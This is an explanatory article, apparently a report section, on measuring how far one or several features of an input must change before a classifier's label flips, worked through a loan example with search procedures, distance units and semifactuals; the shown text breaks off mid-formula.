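# Finding how far one feature, or several together, must change before a classifier's label flips

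## The question, and what to fix before the search

A classifier is a program that takes a description of a case and returns a label, such as spam or not spam, benign or malignant, loan approved or loan refused. Many classifiers compute that label from thousands or millions of learned numbers, and a person can learn very little from reading them about why one particular case got its label. Another way to study the decision is to keep changing one item in the description and rerunning the classifier until the label changes, then measure how far the item had to change. Repeating this with every other item, and then with pairs and triples of items, shows which parts of the description the label depends on, alone or together. Researchers in explainable machine learning usually call the altered case a counterfactual, after the philosophers' term for statements about what would have happened had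 things been different.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank's classifier refuses a loan application. The classifier uses five features, or recorded properties, of the applicant: income, savings, years in the current job, debt repaid, and time since the last late payment. Her values for these features form the *instance*. The classifier computes a single number, the *score*, from these values and approves the loan if the score is at or above a fixed *threshold*. Her score is −1.2 and the threshold is 0, so the label is "refused".

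The score is a weighted sum of the features, about the simplest rule a lender could use. Each weight is how much the score rises when its feature goes up by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the feature's values spread across applicants.

| Feature | Weight (score per standard deviation) | Largest permitted move (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Savings | 0.5 | 1.4 |
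| Years in job | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Debt repaid | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Time since last late payment | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The right-hand column gives each feature's *permitted range*, the values a search may move it to. Income may rise by up to two deviations from its present value, and savings by up to 1.4. The ranges only go upwards because every weight is positive, so lowering a feature would move the score further from approval.

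If income rises by 1.5 deviations and the other four features stay the same, the score gains 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, which brings it to 0 and changes the label to "approved". This changed applicant is a *counterfactual*, a changed version of the instance that receives a different label. The *flip distance* of a feature is the smallest change to it that changes the label while all other features stay fixed, so the flip distance of income is 1.5. Savings would need to rise by 1.2 ÷ 0.5 = 2.4 deviations, but its permitted range stops at 1.4, where the score is only −0.5. Savings therefore has no flip distance within that range, or an infinite one.

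If we plot income on one axis and savings on the other, with the applicant at the origin, the combined changes that bring the score to exactly 0 form a straight line that crosses the income axis at 1.5 and the savings axis at 2.4. This line is a slice of the *decision boundary*, the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one label to another. A single feature's flip distance is the distance from the instance to the boundary, measured parallel to that feature's axis. For a weighted sum, the boundary is flat, so the single-feature changes that reach it are enough to work out every combined change that does. A neural network's boundary can bend and fold back, in which case the single-feature changes are not enough.

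Savings cannot flip the label alone, and neither can debt repaid, which adds at most 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.6 to the score. Moving both to their limits adds 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3, more than the 1.2 needed. Savings and debt repaid therefore form a *flip set*, a set of features that can change the label when moved together within their permitted ranges. They are also a *minimal flip set*, because the label cannot flip if either feature is removed from the set. Income and savings also form a flip set, but not a minimal one, because income can flip the label alone.

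### The flip distance as a formula

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, write the label as the sign of a score and define the nearest counterfactual as the solution of a minimisation problem. Their one-feature version searches over features and amounts at once and keeps only the winner. To get a distance for every feature, pick the feature *j* beforehand, minimise over the amount alone, and add the permitted range:

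$$d_j(x)=\min\{\,|r| \;:\; c(x+r\,e_j)\neq c(x),\; x_j+r\in R_j\,\}$$

Here *x* is the instance, *c* gives the label, *r* is the size of the change, *e_j* is a step of one unit along feature *j*, and *R_j* is the permitted range. For a set *S* of features the change becomes a list *v* with one entry per feature, and the entries outside *S* must be zero:

$$d_S(x)=\min\{\,\lVert v\rVert \;:\; c(x+v)\neq c(x),\; v_k=0 \text{ for } k\notin S,\; x_k+v_k\in R_k \text{ for } k\in S\,\}$$

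The double bars stand for the length of the combined change, for which there are several definitions.

Whether a smallest flipping change exists depends on how the classifier labels a score exactly on the boundary. The bank approves a score of exactly 0, so a rise of 1.5 deviations is enough. If it approved only scores above 0, a rise of 1.5 would leave the application refused, but any larger rise would flip it. There would then be no smallest flipping change. Günther and colleagues note this problem and fix it by stepping very slightly past the boundary. In practice the difference is only a matter of rounding.

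A flip distance of 1.5 means that the label changes at 1.5 and at no smaller distance. Günther and colleagues call a counterfactual "strong" if it is the nearest one and "weak" if it only has a different label, and they point out that practical algorithms run a local search and return the weak kind. If a program reports approval at 1.9 deviations more income, the report is correct, but it doesn't establish the flip distance, because a smaller increase might also lead to approval. A ranking of features based on such figures partly reflects how lucky each search was.

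The number describes only how the classifier responds when all other features stay fixed. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2025) point out in *counterfactuals*, a guide to the software package of that name, that in life a higher income tends to come with a new position and more experience, and so with a higher age. An applicant who follows the number as advice may therefore end up changing several other features too.

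### From the closest possible world to boundary values

The loan example comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Their model sentence tells an applicant that an income of £30,000 led to a refusal and that £45,000 would have led to an offer. They were writing about European data protection law, and their argument was that people can get a usable explanation of an automated decision even if nobody discloses or simplifies the workings of the program. From philosophy they took the idea of the closest possible world, the one that differs as little as possible from the actual world while the outcome is different. To find it they solved

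$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2+d(x,x')$$

where *f* is the score, *y′* the score they wanted and *d* a distance. The squared term penalises an altered case for missing the target score, the other term penalises it for straying from the original, and the procedure raises λ until the score lands close enough to the target. All features may move in this search. The distance settles which ones do.

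Wachter and colleagues say the most closely related work in machine learning is by Martens and Provost, who removed words from web pages until a classifier stopped labelling them "adult". Researchers who try to fool image classifiers were also already computing the smallest change to a picture that alters its label, which Wachter and colleagues describe as a counterfactual under another name.

A feature's absence from the nearest counterfactual is not evidence that the decision doesn't depend on it. In their own experiment, they trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. The nearest counterfactuals changed race for black students but not for white students, though the same network made every prediction. Measuring each feature separately helps, because even a feature that the nearest counterfactual leaves unchanged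 gets its own distance, but this still misses features that matter only in combination.

*Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2019) defines a "b-perturbation" as the minimum change to one feature that flips the class. For example, if an applicant earning 32,000 dollars would have got the loan at 35,000, the b-perturbation of salary is 3,000. The paper's program, CLEAR, finds it by moving one feature at a time within a range of possible values, though some features may never flip the class. For a patient to whom a classifier gave a 0.72 probability of diabetes, CLEAR listed flips at distances of 1.28 for age, 1.32 for glucose and 1.54 for body mass index, measured on rescaled axes.

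They thought the distances were not enough, because a list of flips does not explain how the classifier produces its score or how features interact. In their example, years of employment might affect the score only for salaries below $34,000. So they fitted a regression equation around each instance and used the flips to test it. Their objection is fair, and it is why features are changed in pairs and triples as well as singly.

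Hazard, Resnick and colleagues (2026) give the most recent version in *A Theory of the Mechanics of Information*, which first appeared in October 2025. They define a feature's "boundary value" as the smallest change in that feature alone that yields a different class. This is the flip distance with a sign added to show the direction of the move. When the prediction is a number rather than a label, they require the feature to move far enough to shift the prediction by more than its average error.

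### Making the changed cases instead of finding them

A bank with files on thousands of past applicants might hope to find two who differ only in income, one refused and one approved. The advantage of such a pair is that both applicants are real.

Such pairs hardly exist. *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification* (Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick, 2017) discusses an earlier influence measure that depends on them. For each record, the measure counts the other records that differ from it in only one feature and have a different label. On 12,156 photographs of happy and sad faces, each with 48 × 48 pixels, it gave every pixel an influence of zero, because no two photographs differed in only one pixel. The zeros reflect how thinly the photographs cover the space of possible images, so they are not evidence about what separates a happy face from a sad one.

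Tables are less sparse than photographs, but still too sparse to supply many pairs of cases that have different labels and differ in only one or two features. *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (2020) counted the feature differences between cases on opposite sides of a decision boundary in twenty commonly used public datasets. In nearly every dataset, pairs that differed in one feature made up less than 1 percent of the total, as did pairs that differed in two, and most pairs differed in more than five. Exact matching explains part of this, since two people rarely have the same savings to the dollar. Treating values within 1 percent of each other as equal raised the share of close pairs, but it typically stayed very low. *A Few Good Counterfactuals* (2021) gives this scarcity as the reason some researchers turned to synthetic cases.

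Retrieval still works if more than one feature may differ. The What-If Tool, as Dandl and colleagues describe it, returns the most similar real record with a different label. For the refused applicant, that would be an approved customer who probably differs in all five features, and the comparison would not show which differences mattered. A method called NICE starts from such a neighbour and copies its values into the instance one at a time until the label changes, which already requires classifying applicants who do not exist.

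Generating cases requires querying the classifier, which outsiders who hold only a file of past decisions usually cannot do. The generated cases may also describe impossible people; Sliwinski and colleagues give the example of pregnant men in medical records. Checking that a changed case is realistic is a separate task. But in most datasets, generating cases is the only way to find how far one feature must move while the rest stay fixed.

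### Settings that belong on record

The classifier has to stay the same throughout. If it is retrained, the distances have to be measured again, even if its accuracy stays the same. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) kept the part of each model that turns inputs into internal representations and replaced only the final layer, which draws the boundary. This hardly affected predictive performance but changed the availability and distance of counterfactuals.

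The threshold matters in the same way. If the bank raises it from 0 to 0.5 for the same applicant and weights, income must change by 1.7 ÷ 0.8 = 2.125 deviations, which is more than its range allows, and no feature can flip the decision alone.

With two labels, the target is simply the other label. If the bank had a third, "refer to a clerk", the nearest flip might lead there instead of to approval, so the analyst has to choose whether to accept any other label or require a particular one. Dandl and colleagues define the target as an interval of desired predictions, which also allows a margin, such as approval with a score of at least 0.3.

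Which features to hold fixed depends on the purpose of the search. Dandl and colleagues give country of birth as a feature that a counterfactual should leave unchanged, which is right for advice to an applicant but can be wrong for an audit. If Wachter and colleagues had fixed race, their search could not have revealed the network's dependence on it. A table of results should distinguish fixed features, whose flip distances were not tested, from features that moved through their whole range without flipping the label.

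The analyst must also judge what range to permit for each feature. The range often comes from the data. For a diabetes classifier, Wachter and colleagues capped every variable at the values seen in training. The range can also be set by what a person could achieve, which is usually narrower. In the loan example, savings alone cannot flip the label within the limit of 1.4. With a limit of 2.5 it could, and the analyst would report one more single-feature flip.

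Categorical features, whose values have no order, need their own distance rule. Suppose the bank also records whether an applicant rents, owns or lives with family. There is no natural distance between renting and owning, so *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019) uses a distance of 1 if the value changes and 0 if it does not. If changing a categorical feature alone can flip the label, its flip distance is therefore 1; otherwise it has none. Whether 1 is far or near depends on the unit for the other features. The What-If Tool instead sets the distance for a change to the probability that two random records share a value, so a change counts as larger when most records have the same value. Under either rule, the search must try the real categories. Wachter and colleagues first let race, coded 0 or 1, vary like any number and got values such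 as 0.3 and −1.0. They then ran the search once with each code and kept the closer result.

### The unit can reverse the ranking

The loan decision flips when income changes by 1.5 standard deviations, or when savings changes by 2.4 if we ignore its limit. By this measure, the decision is more sensitive to income. But suppose one standard deviation is $10,000 for income and $2,500 for savings. The same changes are then $15,000 and $6,000, so the decision is more sensitive to savings when we measure in dollars.

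Neither ranking is a mistake. An applicant wondering where to find the money cares about dollars. An analyst comparing dollars with years in a job cannot use raw amounts at all and has to divide each feature by some measure of its spread. The candidates differ in how they treat unusual values:

- The median absolute deviation is the typical distance from the middle value: take the median, list how far each applicant lies from it, and take the median of that list. A few very rich applicants barely affect it, whereas they inflate the standard deviation.
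- A quantile shift counts the share of applicants whom the move overtakes.
- Gower distance divides a numerical change by the feature's whole observed range, counts a categorical change as 1, and averages over all features. The result always lies between 0 and 1.

An example with invented but plausible figures shows how they work in practice. The median absolute deviation is 6,000 dollars for income and 1,000 for savings, and the observed range is 100,000 dollars for income and 50,000 for savings. The income move takes the applicant from the 30th percentile to the 84th, and the savings move from the 60th to the 98th.

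| Unit | Income | Savings | Nearer feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw dollars | 15,000 | 6,000 | Savings |
| Standard deviations | 1.5 | 2.4 | Income |
| Median absolute deviations | 2.5 | 6.0 | Income |
| Percentile points | 54 | 38 | Savings |
| Share of observed range (Gower, before averaging) | 0.15 | 0.12 | Savings |

A single customer can change the order in the last row. If the range of savings is 50,000 dollars only because of one unusual customer, and would otherwise be 20,000, then removing that customer makes the savings move 0.30 of the range, and income is nearer again. Wachter and colleagues suggest starting with the median absolute deviation and refining that choice for the task. That seems sensible for features with long tails, which amounts of money usually have.

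### Measuring a move in several features

Measuring how far one feature moves requires only a unit. When several features move, their changes must be combined into a single distance, usually in one of three ways. The *count of changed features* leaves out how far each one moved. *City-block distance* is the sum of the sizes of the changes. *Euclidean distance*, the straight-line distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

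When all five loan features can change at once, the shortest change that flips the label is 1.5 standard deviations by city-block distance, all of it in income, because income raises the score most per standard deviation. The shortest change by Euclidean distance moves all five features, by 0.81, 0.51, 0.41, 0.31 and 0.20 in the order of the table of weights. Its length is 1.10, or 2.24 by city-block distance. Euclidean distance favors spreading the change because squaring penalizes one large move more than several small ones with the same total. The Euclidean answer is nearly useless to an analyst who wants to know which few features could flip the label, since it names every feature.

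The law-school experiment of Wachter and colleagues shows the effect of both choices on a trained network. They asked what would have to change for a student's predicted grade to equal the average. One student had an earlier grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39.0. With squared Euclidean distance in raw units, the search cut the grade average to 1.5 but lowered the exam score only to 38.4. For another student it proposed a grade average of −1.6. Grades span a few points and exam scores several dozen, so in raw units even a huge change in grades adds little distance, just as the change in savings did in dollars. When they divided each feature by its standard deviation, the first student's grade average fell only to 3.0 and the exam score to 34.0. With city-block distance and median absolute deviations, the grade average stayed at 3.1 and only the exam score changed, again to 34.0.

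That last step changed both the divisor and the way of adding up, so the experiment cannot separate their effects, though city-block distance is expected to favor few changes. An online overview by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists other measures in use, including Mahalanobis distance, which allows for correlation between features, and warns that the choice affects results significantly. In the law-school case, the choice of measure determined whether grades or the exam appeared to keep a student's prediction from changing.

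## Moving one feature until the label changes

Once every feature has a recorded unit and permitted range, a short program can find each flip distance by calling the classifier repeatedly. The program also needs a *step*, which is how far the feature moves between calls, and a *tolerance*, which is the largest error in the final distance that the analyst will accept.

### The search, step by step

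1. Classify the unchanged instance and note its label.
2. Move the feature one step up and one step down from its original value, keep every other feature as it was, and classify both altered cases. Do the same at two steps, three steps and so on. Leave out values beyond the permitted range, but test the ends of the range even if they fall between steps.
3. Stop at the first distance where the label changes. The boundary lies between this value and the one before it on the same side.
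4. Narrow that gap by bisection. Classify the value halfway across it. If the label is still the original one, the boundary lies further out, and otherwise further in. Repeat until the gap is smaller than the tolerance. If the label changed on both sides at the same step, narrow both gaps and keep the shorter distance.
5. Record the outer end of the gap, where the label has changed, and the direction of the move. If the search reaches both ends of the range without a change, record "no flip" together with the range and the step.

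In the loan example, the search moves income in steps of 0.4 standard deviations, with a tolerance of 0.01. Income is only allowed to rise, so the search only tries increases. Rises of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 give scores of −0.88, −0.56 and −0.24, all refusals, and a rise of 1.6 gives 0.08, an approval. The boundary lies between 1.2 and 1.6, and the search narrows this gap by repeatedly testing its midpoint. The bank refuses at 1.4, approves at 1.5, and refuses at 1.45, 1.475, 1.4875 and 1.49375. After ten calls to the classifier, the gap runs from 1.49375 to 1.5, a width of about 0.006, which is within the tolerance.

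If the range of feature *j* extends *U* upwards and *D* downwards, the step is *s* and the tolerance is ε, the number of calls is at most

$$N_j=\left\lceil \frac{U}{s}\right\rceil+\left\lceil \frac{D}{s}\right\rceil+2\left\lceil \log_2\frac{s}{\varepsilon}\right\rceil$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding up, and the factor 2 applies only when both sides flip at the same step. The other four loan features never flip, so they cost only their steps, 17 calls in all. With one call for the unchanged application, the whole search takes 28. Steps of 0.01 without bisection would take 791 calls for the same precision.

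Halving the tolerance adds only one call per gap, while halving the step size doubles the number of steps. The only good reason to use small steps is therefore to avoid missing a flip.

### Flips that the search misses

Suppose the bank replaces its weighted sum with a classifier that learned an odd pattern from its training records. The classifier approves this applicant if her income rises by 0.5 to 0.7 deviations, refuses her between 0.7 and 1.5, and approves her again from 1.5 upwards. The flip distance of income is now 0.5, but some searches miss it.

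| Search | Income rises tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of 0.4, then bisection | 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6, then midpoints | 1.5 |
| Bisection alone, range up to 2.0 | 2.0, 1.0, 1.5, 1.25 and so on | 1.5 |
| Bisection alone, range up to 1.2 | 1.2 | No flip |
| Steps of 0.2, then bisection | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, then midpoints | 0.5 |

The steps of 0.4 skip the band of approvals. Bisection alone does worse because it needs different labels at the two ends of the range. If the range stops at 1.2, both ends are refusals, and the program reports no flip even though the label flips at 0.5.

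Bisection alone is safe if the score can only rise as the feature rises. One call at the end of the range then shows whether the label flips at all, and the loan search drops to 14 calls. If the score might also fall, a step search guarantees only that it has not skipped a band at least as wide as the step.

An analyst who can inspect the classifier's internals may not have to guess a step size. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no tests, compares income with a finite list of thresholds, and the label can change only at one of them. Running the tree once between each neighbouring pair of thresholds gives the exact flip distance.

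The search can also skip ahead if the analyst knows a limit on how fast the score can change. Suppose a change of one deviation in income never moves the score by more than 1.6. The application is 1.2 short of the threshold, so no rise below 1.2 ÷ 1.6 = 0.75 can flip the label, and the search can jump straight to 0.75. Under the original weighted sum, the score there is −0.6, so the search can jump another 0.6 ÷ 1.6 = 0.375, and so on. After eight jumps it reaches 1.494, and no smaller rise can flip the label. For a large neural network, though, the limit an analyst can prove may be so high that the jumps become tiny.

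The search can also continue past the first flip to the end of the feature's range. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026), on software that helps to judge oil and gas prospects, does this kind of sweep. It varies one feature of an instance in fine steps, holds the rest constant, and passes all the altered cases to the model without aiming for a particular prediction. A sweep requires more model calls than stopping at the first flip, but it shows every band of values with the same label that is wider than the step. Its results can also be used to calculate the necessity score, which is the share of tried changes that change the label.

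### Categories and more than two labels

Changing a categorical feature means replacing its value rather than adding to it, as Artelt, Olsen and Tierney explain in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026). If the applicant rents, the program replaces "rents" with "owns" and then with "lives with family", and classifies each version. It has no direction or step size to choose, and no interval to bisect. A feature with *m* categories takes *m* − 1 calls to the classifier. These cover every possible value, so if the search finds no flip, none exists for that feature. A search over a numeric feature can rarely establish this, but it can for a count, such as the number of children, if the program changes the count by one at a time.

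With more than two labels, the search should record the first distance at which each other label appears. Suppose the bank refers applications with scores from −0.4 up to 0 to a clerk. Raising income by 1.0 deviations then changes the label from "refused" to "referred", and raising it by 1.5 changes the label to "approved". A program that stops at the first change of label records only 1.0. To find the distance to approval, it must continue searching, and the bisection must test whether the label is "approved", not whether it differs from "refused". Changing any other feature alone within its range leaves the application refused.

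For *p* features and *k* labels there are at most *p* × (*k* − 1) such distances, so at most ten for the loan with three labels. There are usually fewer, because changing some features alone never produces some of the labels.

### The loan application, feature by feature

With the original weighted sum and two labels, the search gives this record:

| Feature | Move needed | Largest permitted move | Score at that limit | Entry |
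|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.4 | Flip at 1.5 |
| Savings | 2.4 | 1.4 | −0.5 | No flip up to 1.4 |
| Years in job | 3.0 | 1.0 | −0.8 | No flip up to 1.0 |
| Debt repaid | 4.0 | 2.0 | −0.6 | No flip up to 2.0 |
| Time since last late payment | 6.0 | 2.0 | −0.8 | No flip up to 2.0 |

The second column is 1.2 divided by each weight. A program given only labels could not find the last four values, because it never moves those features far enough to change the label. Hazard and colleagues' formula lets the feature take any real number, so their boundary values would include all five.

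If the classifier returns a score as well as a label, the score at each feature's limit is worth recording. Years in job needs a smaller change than debt repaid to flip the label (3.0 against 4.0), but the bank permits so little change in years in job that the application ends up further from approval. Savings and debt repaid bring the application closest to approval, so an analyst looking for features to combine would do better to start with those two.

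### CLEAR

Researchers varied one input at a time well before anyone spoke of counterfactuals in machine learning. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) describes work from 2002 in which Féraud and Clérot moved one input of a neural network across a chosen interval, kept the others fixed and measured the change in the output. They did this for clusters of cases, and Lemaire and Féraud later did something similar for individual cases.

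White and d'Avila Garcez gave the fullest early account of searching for the point where the label flips. Their program, CLEAR, changes each feature from its original value in regular steps and queries the classifier after each step. If there are several labels, it repeats the search for each target label.

The patient mentioned earlier, with a 0.72 probability of diabetes, comes from a well-known set of records with eight numerical features. A small neural network classified these records. CLEAR's report on this patient gives the values used to calculate the three flip distances, in standardised units, where 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

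| Feature | Patient's value | Value at which the label flips | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.36 | −0.92 | 1.28 |
| Glucose | 0.24 | −1.08 | 1.32 |
| Body mass index | 0.65 | −0.89 | 1.54 |

The patient is a little above average on all three features, and any one of them would have to drop to about one standard deviation below average before the network's label changed. The row for age is useless as advice because the patient can't become younger, but it describes the network as well as the other rows do.

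The first two rows may be in the wrong order, even though their distances are given to two decimals. CLEAR moves in fixed steps, and White and d'Avila Garcez describe no refinement afterwards, so each distance may be too long by up to one step. If the step was larger than 0.04, glucose could need a smaller change than age. Bisection would settle the order with a few extra calls to the classifier, and White and d'Avila Garcez list a more efficient search as future work. A run over 100 instances took 40 to 80 minutes on a desktop computer, including the time to generate artificial cases and fit the regressions.

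On the diabetes records, White and d'Avila Garcez found only about three flips per instance to add to the data for its regression. On average, the other five features did not change the label anywhere in their range. A single-feature analysis of a real classifier may therefore consist mostly of "no flip" entries, like the loan table.

The second worked example is a patient with a probability of 0.69. This patient's label flips when glucose falls by 0.557, less than half the distance for the first patient, although their probabilities are almost the same. The comparison is loose because the examples may come from separately trained networks. But even within one network, instances with similar probabilities can have different flip distances, because the path to the boundary depends on where the instance starts.

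### Flip distance and gradient

A quicker way to estimate how much a feature matters is to compute the *gradient*, the list of rates at which the score changes as each feature starts to move. Baehrens and colleagues proposed explaining single decisions with the gradient of the probability that the classifier assigns to a class. They read a large entry as a sign that the corresponding feature strongly influences the label at that point.

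The gradient also gives an estimate of the flip distance. If *g* is the gap between the score and the threshold, and the score *f* keeps changing at its initial rate, then

$$d_j\approx\frac{g}{\left|\partial f/\partial x_j\right|}$$

For a weighted sum, the score changes at a constant rate, so the estimate is exact. The gradient of the loan score is the list of weights, and 1.2 ÷ 0.8 gives 1.5 again.

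When the score is curved, a feature's gradient can be completely misleading about how far the feature must move to change the label. Baehrens and colleagues give the example of three clusters in a horizontal row, where the middle one has a different label from its neighbours. Only the horizontal position matters for the label. But the probability of the middle cluster's class peaks at the cluster's centre, so the gradient there is zero in both directions, and the horizontal feature looks as irrelevant as the vertical one.

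A score with the same shape, *x*² − 1, shows how large the error can be. Here *x* is the horizontal position, and the label changes when the score reaches 0. At *x* = 0 the gradient is zero, but the label flips at a distance of 1 in either direction. At *x* = 0.1 the score is −0.99 and the gradient is 0.2, so the estimated flip distance is 0.99 ÷ 0.2 = 4.95, while the true distance is 0.9.

Baehrens and colleagues suggest using second derivatives, which measure how fast the gradient changes. In their example, these pick out the horizontal feature but don't show whether to move left or right. Second derivatives also fail where the probability is completely flat. For such cases, Baehrens and colleagues suggest future methods based on the distance to the border, which they expect to need much more computation. For one feature at a time, the extra computation is modest, as the 28 calls for the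 loan show.

Flat regions are common. Günther and colleagues point out that a decision tree's output is constant between split points, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives no useful information. A step search works on a tree as it does on any other classifier.

The gradient can also overstate a feature's effect. Suppose a lender's score rises with savings by 2 per standard deviation at first, but levels off after 0.3 standard deviations. Raising savings can then add only 0.6 to the score, half of the 1.2 the applicant needs, so it never flips the label. Yet savings has a larger gradient than income, and the formula predicts a flip at 1.2 ÷ 2 = 0.6 standard deviations.

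A step search needs only labels, but a gradient can be computed only from a smooth score. For classifiers that return only a label, Baehrens and colleagues trained a second, smoother model to imitate the first and used that model's gradient. With little smoothing, the gradient vanished inside each class. With more, it pointed towards the border, but with too much, some of the gradients pointed the wrong way. When a classifier does supply a gradient, the gradient is useful for deciding which features to search first.

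### "Even if" statements

The bisection for income stops with the label flipping somewhere between 1.49375 and 1.5 standard deviations. The outer end, 1.5, is the counterfactual. With the standard deviation of $10,000 used earlier, the applicant would get the loan if she earned $15,000 more. The inner end gives what researchers call a *semifactual*: even if she earned $14,900 more, the bank would refuse her. If no permitted change to a feature flips the label, the semifactual uses the largest permitted change. For savings, that is 1.4 standard deviations, so even if she saved another $3,500, the bank would refuse her.

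Kenny and Keane (2020), in *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning*, produce semifactuals in nearly the same way. Their program makes the changes that lead to a counterfactual but stops before the label changes. They name one earlier relevant work, by Nugent, Doyle and Cunningham (2009), on *a fortiori* arguments, which reason from a stronger case to a weaker one. For example, if the bank refuses someone with $3,500 more in savings than she has, we would expect it to refuse her too.

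There is no agreed definition of a semifactual. Artelt and colleagues identify two conflicting aims, which are to change the input as much as possible and to change few features. A one-feature search meets the second aim by design, so only the first remains. *Even-if Explanations* (2024), a formal treatment of semifactuals, likewise holds that a larger difference makes a more convincing explanation. Artelt and colleagues list one definition based only on the largest change that keeps the label, but note that it makes sense only for features with categories. On an open-ended scale there may be no largest change, but here the permitted range sets a limit.

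The largest change that keeps the label can be the wrong one to report. Under the classifier with the odd band of approvals, the bank refuses the applicant at a rise of 1.4 deviations, so "you would be refused even if your income rose by 1.4" is true. But it also suggests that smaller rises would fail, when a rise of 0.6 would get her the loan. The safe choice is the last value before the first flip, which is the inner end of the gap if the steps are small enough to detect that flip. Steps of 0.2 lead to a value just under 0.5, while steps of 0.4 miss the band and lead to one just under 1.5. *Even if Explanations* (2023), a survey of earlier work, includes a related requirement that the change should preferably involve one feature and that the unchanged outcome should not depend on subtle interactions with other features.

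Researchers have also tried to explain why the label stays the same. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) tracks how much each feature contributes to the prediction as the case moves from the original to the semifactual. The changed feature's contribution must fall, and the explanation names the other feature whose contribution rises most. For example, a lender might keep approving an applicant as her income falls because it gives savings more weight at low incomes. This can't happen with the report's example loan score, which is a weighted sum, because changing one feature doesn't affect how much the others contribute.

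*Even if* (2022) gives the example of an application that would still fail if the applicant earned $500 more a month and had no second credit card, and suggests reading it as advice on where not to put effort. That would be bad advice for the loan applicant, because saving $3,500 won't get her approved on its own but will if she also repays enough debt. The claim that saving wouldn't change the decision holds only while her other features stay the same.

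### What a flip proves, and what "no flip" leaves open

A flip is a pair of inputs that differ in only one feature but get different labels from the classifier. It proves that the label depends on that feature, at least for this instance. Anyone with access to the classifier can check this with two calls, without approximating the classifier or knowing how it works. If an auditor changes only the country of birth on an application and the refusal becomes an approval, the bank cannot claim that its classifier ignores country of birth.

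One applicant's counterfactual proves little about other people. An applicant with the same record but one more standard deviation of years in her job starts at a score of −0.8, and her label flips when income rises by 1.0 instead of 1.5. More generally, Günther and colleagues show that if we know only that the score is a smooth function, a counterfactual does not reduce the complexity of the set of functions the classifier might be using. It does reduce that complexity if we also know a limit on how fast the score can change, because a flip at one point then constrains the scores around it.

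A flip also doesn't identify a single reason for the decision. Changing income flips the label at 1.5, but it is equally true that the bank refused the applicant because her savings were too low for someone on her income.

"No flip" is a weaker finding, because the step may have been too coarse or the flip may lie just beyond the permitted range. Even a search over every possible value would show only that the feature cannot change the label *alone*. Savings has no flip in the loan table, yet it has the second-largest weight in the score. If the applicant first raises her savings by the permitted 1.4 deviations, the score rises to −0.5, and the increase in income she needs falls from 1.5 deviations to 0.625. Even a feature that is enough to decide the case can get "no flip". If a classifier has two separate grounds for refusal, each sufficient without the other, removing either one leaves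 the refusal in place, so both features get "no flip".

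## Moving pairs and triples of features

When a classifier has two separate grounds for refusal, moving two features at once can reveal what the one-feature search misses.

### Either fault or both faults

Suppose a lender's classifier checks for only two faults, an unpaid tax bill and an address it cannot verify, and the lender refuses an applicant who has both. The classifier's rule could be to refuse anyone with at least one fault, or to refuse only people with both.

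| What changes | Rule: either fault is enough | Rule: both faults needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Refused | Refused |
| Tax bill | Refused | Approved |
| Address | Refused | Approved |
| Tax bill and address | Approved | Approved |

If either fault is enough for a refusal, neither change flips the label alone, so the only minimal flip set is the pair. The one-feature search gives both features the same entry as a feature the classifier ignores, such as eye colour. If the refusal needs both faults, each change flips the label alone, so there are two minimal flip sets of one feature each. These results are easy to misread, because two separate flips here mean that the faults led to the refusal jointly, while a flip that takes both changes means that each fault was enough by itself.

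Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, illustrate the problem with the logical expression "1 OR 1". Someone who knows logic will still answer 1 if we hide either one of the values, so testing them one at a time suggests that neither matters. They were criticising two earlier methods that judged each feature by how the prediction changed when that feature alone was ignored. The sweep in *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* has the same weakness, and would give both faults a necessity score of zero under the "either" rule.

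The counterpart of a flip set is an *abductive explanation*, a set of features whose present values guarantee the label whatever values the other features take, and from which no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee. Under the "either" rule, the tax bill is one abductive explanation and the address is another. Under the "both" rule, the only abductive explanation contains both features. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) builds on the known result that every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every minimal flip set. If the two shared no feature, changing the features in the flip set could flip the label while the abductive explanation's features kept their values, so the label would not be guaranteed.

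*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) points out that a feature therefore belongs to some abductive explanation exactly when it belongs to some minimal flip set. So a complete list of minimal flip sets names every feature that the decision depends on within the permitted ranges, while a list of single flips can miss some of them.

Even a very small neural network can give an input a label that no single feature change will flip. *Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2022) gives an example with three binary inputs, all set to 1. Fixing the third input guarantees the label, and so does fixing the first two. The smallest changes that flip it are therefore to the first and third inputs together or to the second and third together. Voting can have a similar effect. An example in *ASTERYX* (2022) uses a random forest, which takes a vote among decision trees. Changing two features from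 0 to 1 changes two trees' votes, which flips the forest's label.

### Linear scores without limits

For a weighted sum whose features can move any distance, pairs and triples add nothing new. One feature alone has the flip distance *d_j* = *g* / |*w_j*|, where *g* is again the gap to the threshold and *w_j* is the feature's weight. A set *S* has to close the same gap with all its changes together:

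$$\sum_{j\in S} w_j v_j = g$$

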